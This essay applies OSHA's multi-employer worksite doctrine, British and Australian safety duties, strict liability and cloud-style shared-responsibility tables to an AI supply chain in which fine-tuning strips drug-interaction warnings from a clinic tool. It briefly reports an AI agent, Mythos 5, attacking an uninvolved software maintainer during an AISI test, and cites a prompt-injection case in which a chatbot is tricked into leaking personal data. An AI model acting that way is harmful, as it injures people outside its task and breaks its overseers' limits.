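Worksite law mostly assumes that work happens in a place with boundaries. OSHA defines a correcting employer as one on "the same worksite" as the exposing employer, and the Eighth Circuit tied a general contractor's duty to places where the contractor has its own workers. The software firm may have nobody at any of the 40 clinics, so on a literal reading it could count as neither a correcting nor a controlling employer.

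Rabinowitz's argument about franchises suggests a way around this. A company that franchises its brand may inspect its outlets, threaten to end their agreements if they break its rules, and require them to buy particular equipment, all without employing anyone there. She thinks OSHA could treat such a company as a controlling employer under existing law, though she acknowledges that the agency has been reluctant to use the policy this way. For AI, lawmakers could define the site as one version of a product together with every place that uses it. That definition would suit the clinics but would be less useful for an AI agent that can act anywhere on the internet, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test.

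An inspector can see a missing guardrail from the street, but a treatment note without a warning looks complete, and may be complete if the patient takes only one drug. The inspector would need to run a test, much as an electrician tests an outlet for a missing ground wire. The test only helps if the inspector has the version of the system that the clinic used when the note was written. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, recommends event records that connect the model's identity with its decisions, its safety settings, any human intervention and its update history. With such records, an inspector could reproduce the fault months later. The records would also contain patients' details, so access would need limits.

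Stopping work on a building site is usually safe, but if the developer cuts off the software firm's access, the clinics lose their drafting tool and, having cancelled the old checker, may have no automatic interaction warnings. A rule that gives a company the power to stop an AI product should also require a fallback. With open weights, the decision to stop belongs to the clinics and, if it runs the model, the software firm.

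### When no specific standard applies

The table's first assumption was that a specific standard covered the missing warning. OSHA has no such standard, so it would have to rely on the General Duty Clause, under which it could cite only the exposing employer. It could not cite the firm that removed the warning or the developer that might have demanded a test.

OSHA could still try to show that one of them was a joint employer of the clinics' staff. According to Rabinowitz, joint employment depends mainly on who controls the manner and means of the work, along with factors such as who supplies the tools, sets the hours and pays the workers. The software firm supplies a tool, but it doesn't pay the doctors or tell them how to treat patients, so it would almost certainly not qualify. For most AI hazards, then, current US policy would give duties only to the deployer.

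One remedy is a standard that would require any company that modifies a model for use in prescribing to test it before and after the change on a published list of dangerous drug combinations, and to give the results to everyone who uses the new version. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. The rule would not depend on how the model works, so it wouldn't become obsolete with each new release. OSHA has already made suppliers responsible to people they do not employ. As Rabinowitz notes, its standard on hazardous chemicals requires manufacturers and distributors to inform other companies' workers of the dangers.

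However, someone would have to write such a standard for each known hazard, and regulators cannot write one for a hazard they have not thought of. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act's detailed process rules on these grounds. They argue that compliance can become box-ticking, and that whether it makes AI safer depends on how well the regulator predicted the necessary steps.

Britain's general duties avoid this problem. According to HSE, most of the law it enforces comes from the 1974 Act, which sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. HSE therefore regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces HSE covers, without waiting for AI-specific rules. The disadvantage is uncertainty, which American builders already complain about under the controlling employer's duty. In Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure*, Kevin Cannon of the Associated General Contractors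 of America asks OSHA to state its expectations "in black and white".

Combining a general duty for every company in the chain with specific standards for well-known hazards, such as drug interactions, would probably work better than using either alone. Small firms could look up what to do in the standards, and the general duty would cover hazards that have no standard yet.

### When the person at risk has no employer there

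The second assumption was that patients count as workers. The General Duty Clause requires the clinic chain to protect its nurses, but a patient is not its employee, so the chain is not an exposing employer in relation to the patient. That was the only role that still carried a duty without a specific standard, so the 1970 Act would give no company a duty to prevent the bleeding.

Other American law covers part of the gap. The patient might sue the clinic for malpractice or the software firm for selling a defective product, but only after an injury. A standard under the 1970 Act would not solve the problem either, because that Act is meant to protect people at work, and missing warnings in a clinic mostly endanger patients.

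British and Australian law deal with this more directly, because they also require a business to protect people it doesn't employ from the risks of its work. A similar rule for AI could give any organisation that exposes people to an AI system the duties of an exposing employer towards them. The clinic chain would then have the same duties to its patients that a subcontractor without authority has to its crew.

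Some people have no exposing company to warn them or move them away from a hazard. The pedestrian killed in Sudbury had no connection with the roadworks, and the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked had no part in AISI's test. The companies that control the source of the hazard have to protect such people directly. The creating and controlling duties therefore matter more for an AI system that can affect strangers than on a fenced site, where nearly everyone has an employer who can order them to stand back.

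### Could a developer supervise thousands of customers?

A general contractor may have a hundred subcontractors on a large project, but a model developer can have tens of thousands of business customers, and its staff do not understand the work most of them do. The developer could not inspect them all as a contractor inspects a building site, and a rule requiring this would probably make it refuse small customers.

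But a controlling employer does not have to watch everything. In one of OSHA's examples, a factory owner hires a sandblasting firm with a good record. The owner inspects the firm's work once a week, talks to the firm by telephone and reads the firm's own inspection reports. If the firm's respirators failed between visits and nobody told the owner, OSHA would not cite the owner. Much of this supervision is reading what the contractor supplies.

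A developer could do the same with test results. Suppose it has 18,000 business customers, one in twenty of which sells a medical product, and its staff need two hours to review each medical seller's results. Reviewing all 900 would take 1,800 hours, about one person's working year. The developer could also retest a random sample to discourage customers from inventing results.

Some kinds of help take a developer the same effort however many customers it has. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that developers issue detailed model cards, documents that describe a model and its tests, and explain the purpose and limits of those tests. The health software firm would have found it useful to read that nobody had tested interaction warnings after fine-tuning.

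Regulators can also influence developers through their customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource important work to ensure that their suppliers disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers. A health regulator could impose a similar rule on clinics. A single clinic has little power to negotiate with a large developer, but the developer would have a commercial reason to offer suitable terms if every clinic needed them. Reed and colleagues expect developers to resist making promises about AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict, so such terms may do more to provide information than to guarantee behaviour.

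These measures would not catch every dishonest customer, but under a duty of reasonable care, a developer is not punished for what it could not have discovered.

### Would companies give up control to avoid the duty?

If duties follow control, a company can reduce them by controlling less. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. *IBP v. Herman* suggests that a developer might do this by keeping the right to close accounts, which it needs for commercial reasons, and giving up every right to require a repair. Monitoring creates a similar problem. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance.

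This is the most serious objection, and no single change to the rules fully answers it. The Australian approach deals with control that a company gives up only by contract. The duty not to create a hazard also helps, because it depends on what a company did rather than what it can still control. A developer that publishes weights would have to answer for how it tested the model before release, when it had complete control. Ontario's approach goes further by requiring a company to prove it was diligent, but it could make thousands of blameless firms defend themselves.

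Under the US and Australian tests, what a company ought to have known counts, so it benefits less from staying ignorant. Regulators can also give companies credit for looking for problems. According to Reed and colleagues, Britain's data protection regulator says organisations that report their own failures can expect it to take this into account.

Some incentive to release weights would remain. Lawmakers may accept this for models that do little harm, since open weights also let a firm examine and fix a model without permission. For a model that could help someone attack a hospital's network, the duty has to apply to the decision to publish the weights.

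### Would shared duties blur the blame?

Giving the same duty to four companies could make each less careful. Widder and Nafus, cited by Cen and colleagues, interviewed engineers and found that people working on AI components took responsibility for what they directly controlled and might ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. The Grenfell Tower fire shows what can happen when every firm trusts the next. An inspectorate may also struggle to prove a case if each company blames the others.

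However, giving the duty to one company is not safer. Laufer and colleagues observe that requiring safety work only from the original developer risks giving a "free pass" to specialists who build risky products. Rules aimed only at specialists may miss the largest firms with the most influence over the technology. In the clinic example, the developer would have tested the wrong version thoroughly if it alone had the duty, and the software firm would have had little reason to test if only the clinics had it.

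It would be better to give each company a different check. The developer should find out how typical fine-tuning affects warnings, the software firm should test its finished version, and the clinics should compare that version with their existing safeguards before removing them. If a warning still disappears, an inspector can ask each company for the record of its own check, and no company can point to another's instead. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, similarly recommends making shared responsibilities explicit so that someone is accountable even when many parties are involved.

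### Strict liability for the cheapest cost avoider

Economists of law would instead put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If that party were strictly liable, the court would not have to decide how many inspections were reasonable. The liable company would itself have to weigh the cost of precautions against the cost of accidents, and the patient would receive compensation, which OSHA's penalties do not provide.

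That company can be hard to identify. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) discusses a patient misled by AI-generated medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added safeguards, a platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. The paper quotes two legal scholars, Price and Cohen, who wrote in 2024 that neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider". Sometimes the company is easier to identify. Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* argues that a financial firm with its own compliance staff can prevent breaches of securities law more cheaply than the developer of a generic model.

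Some invented figures show why it can be a mistake to choose one party even when the cheapest is known. Suppose missing warnings would cause £100,000 of harm a year. The software firm's test costs £5,000 and prevents 80% of the harm. Keeping the old checker costs the clinics £10,000 and prevents 90%. If the two precautions fail independently, the totals are:

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
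|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Software firm's test | £5,000 | £20,000 | £25,000 |
| Clinics' old checker | £10,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Both | £15,000 | £2,000 | £17,000 |

If only one party is to be liable, the best choice is the clinic chain, at a total cost of £20,000. It would keep the checker. It would also gain by paying the firm £5,000 for a test that prevents a further £8,000 of harm, so in theory both precautions would be taken. In practice, the clinics may be unable to tell whether the firm ran a proper test, and a firm with no liability has little reason to run one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same general lesson from the economics of accidents, that where several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that spares one of them any loss encourages that party to spend too little on prevention.

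Lawmakers can divide the cost instead. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that the Colorado law that replaced the state's 2024 AI Act divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination cases about important decisions. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) recommends a model based on American law for cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor pays its share and must prove any claim that its share should be smaller. The patient would then not have to separate the developer's contribution from the software firm's. The paper also recommends reducing a developer's liability when a company downstream strips out its safeguards. This seems fair when the removal is deliberate, but less fair in the clinic example, where the developer could have foreseen that ordinary fine-tuning would weaken the warnings.

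Strict liability is useful alongside preventive duties, especially for harms that no standard covers, but it does not replace them. A small software firm may not have the money to compensate a badly injured patient, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has less reason to take care. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers of AI agents could discourage use of the agents if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The prospect of liability also does not, by itself, allow a court to order a test before the first patient bleeds.

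### Shared-responsibility tables

Cloud companies already publish tables that divide security work between themselves and their customers. *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025) explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Google each secure the buildings, hardware and underlying software, while customers maintain and secure their own data. The boundary is fairly clear because a customer does not normally alter the provider's machines.

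Two industry groups extended the idea to AI in 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and calls for "exactly one accountable party" for each component, to prevent overlaps and what it describes as a cycle of finger-pointing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) distributes 247 control objectives among five supply chain roles.

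In CoSAI's worked example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it. The cloud company must keep customers' systems separate, the application developer must limit what the chatbot can reach, and the organisation using it must classify its data and plan for incidents. Four companies are therefore responsible for the same hazard, each with a different control. This division of duties resembles the reply to the objection about blurred blame, and it is more precise than anything in OSHA's directive.

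The clinic example is harder to fit into the framework. CoSAI counts a company that significantly modifies a model for distribution as a model provider, and one that makes only light changes, such as writing prompts, as an application developer. It does not specify how much fine-tuning is significant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is clearer, because it counts companies that develop and distribute fine-tuned models as model providers. Under that definition, both the software firm and the original developer qualify. But the missing warning came from the interaction between the original model and the new training, and nobody can divide the finished weights into one component for each company.

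Making only one party accountable also removes the protection of overlapping duties. If the table assigned interaction warnings to the software firm, the clinics could cancel the old checker and say that warnings were somebody else's job. That would not excuse them under Australian law. The tables would work better if they named one company to lead each check and required the others to act on what they could see. The tables are voluntary, so a regulator or a contract would also have to make companies follow them.

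For AI agents, the Cloud Security Alliance adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. This gives an injured person or an inspector someone to approach. But if the clinic chain were the owner, it would be answerable for fine-tuning it had not done and could not examine, and it would still need the software firm's test results.
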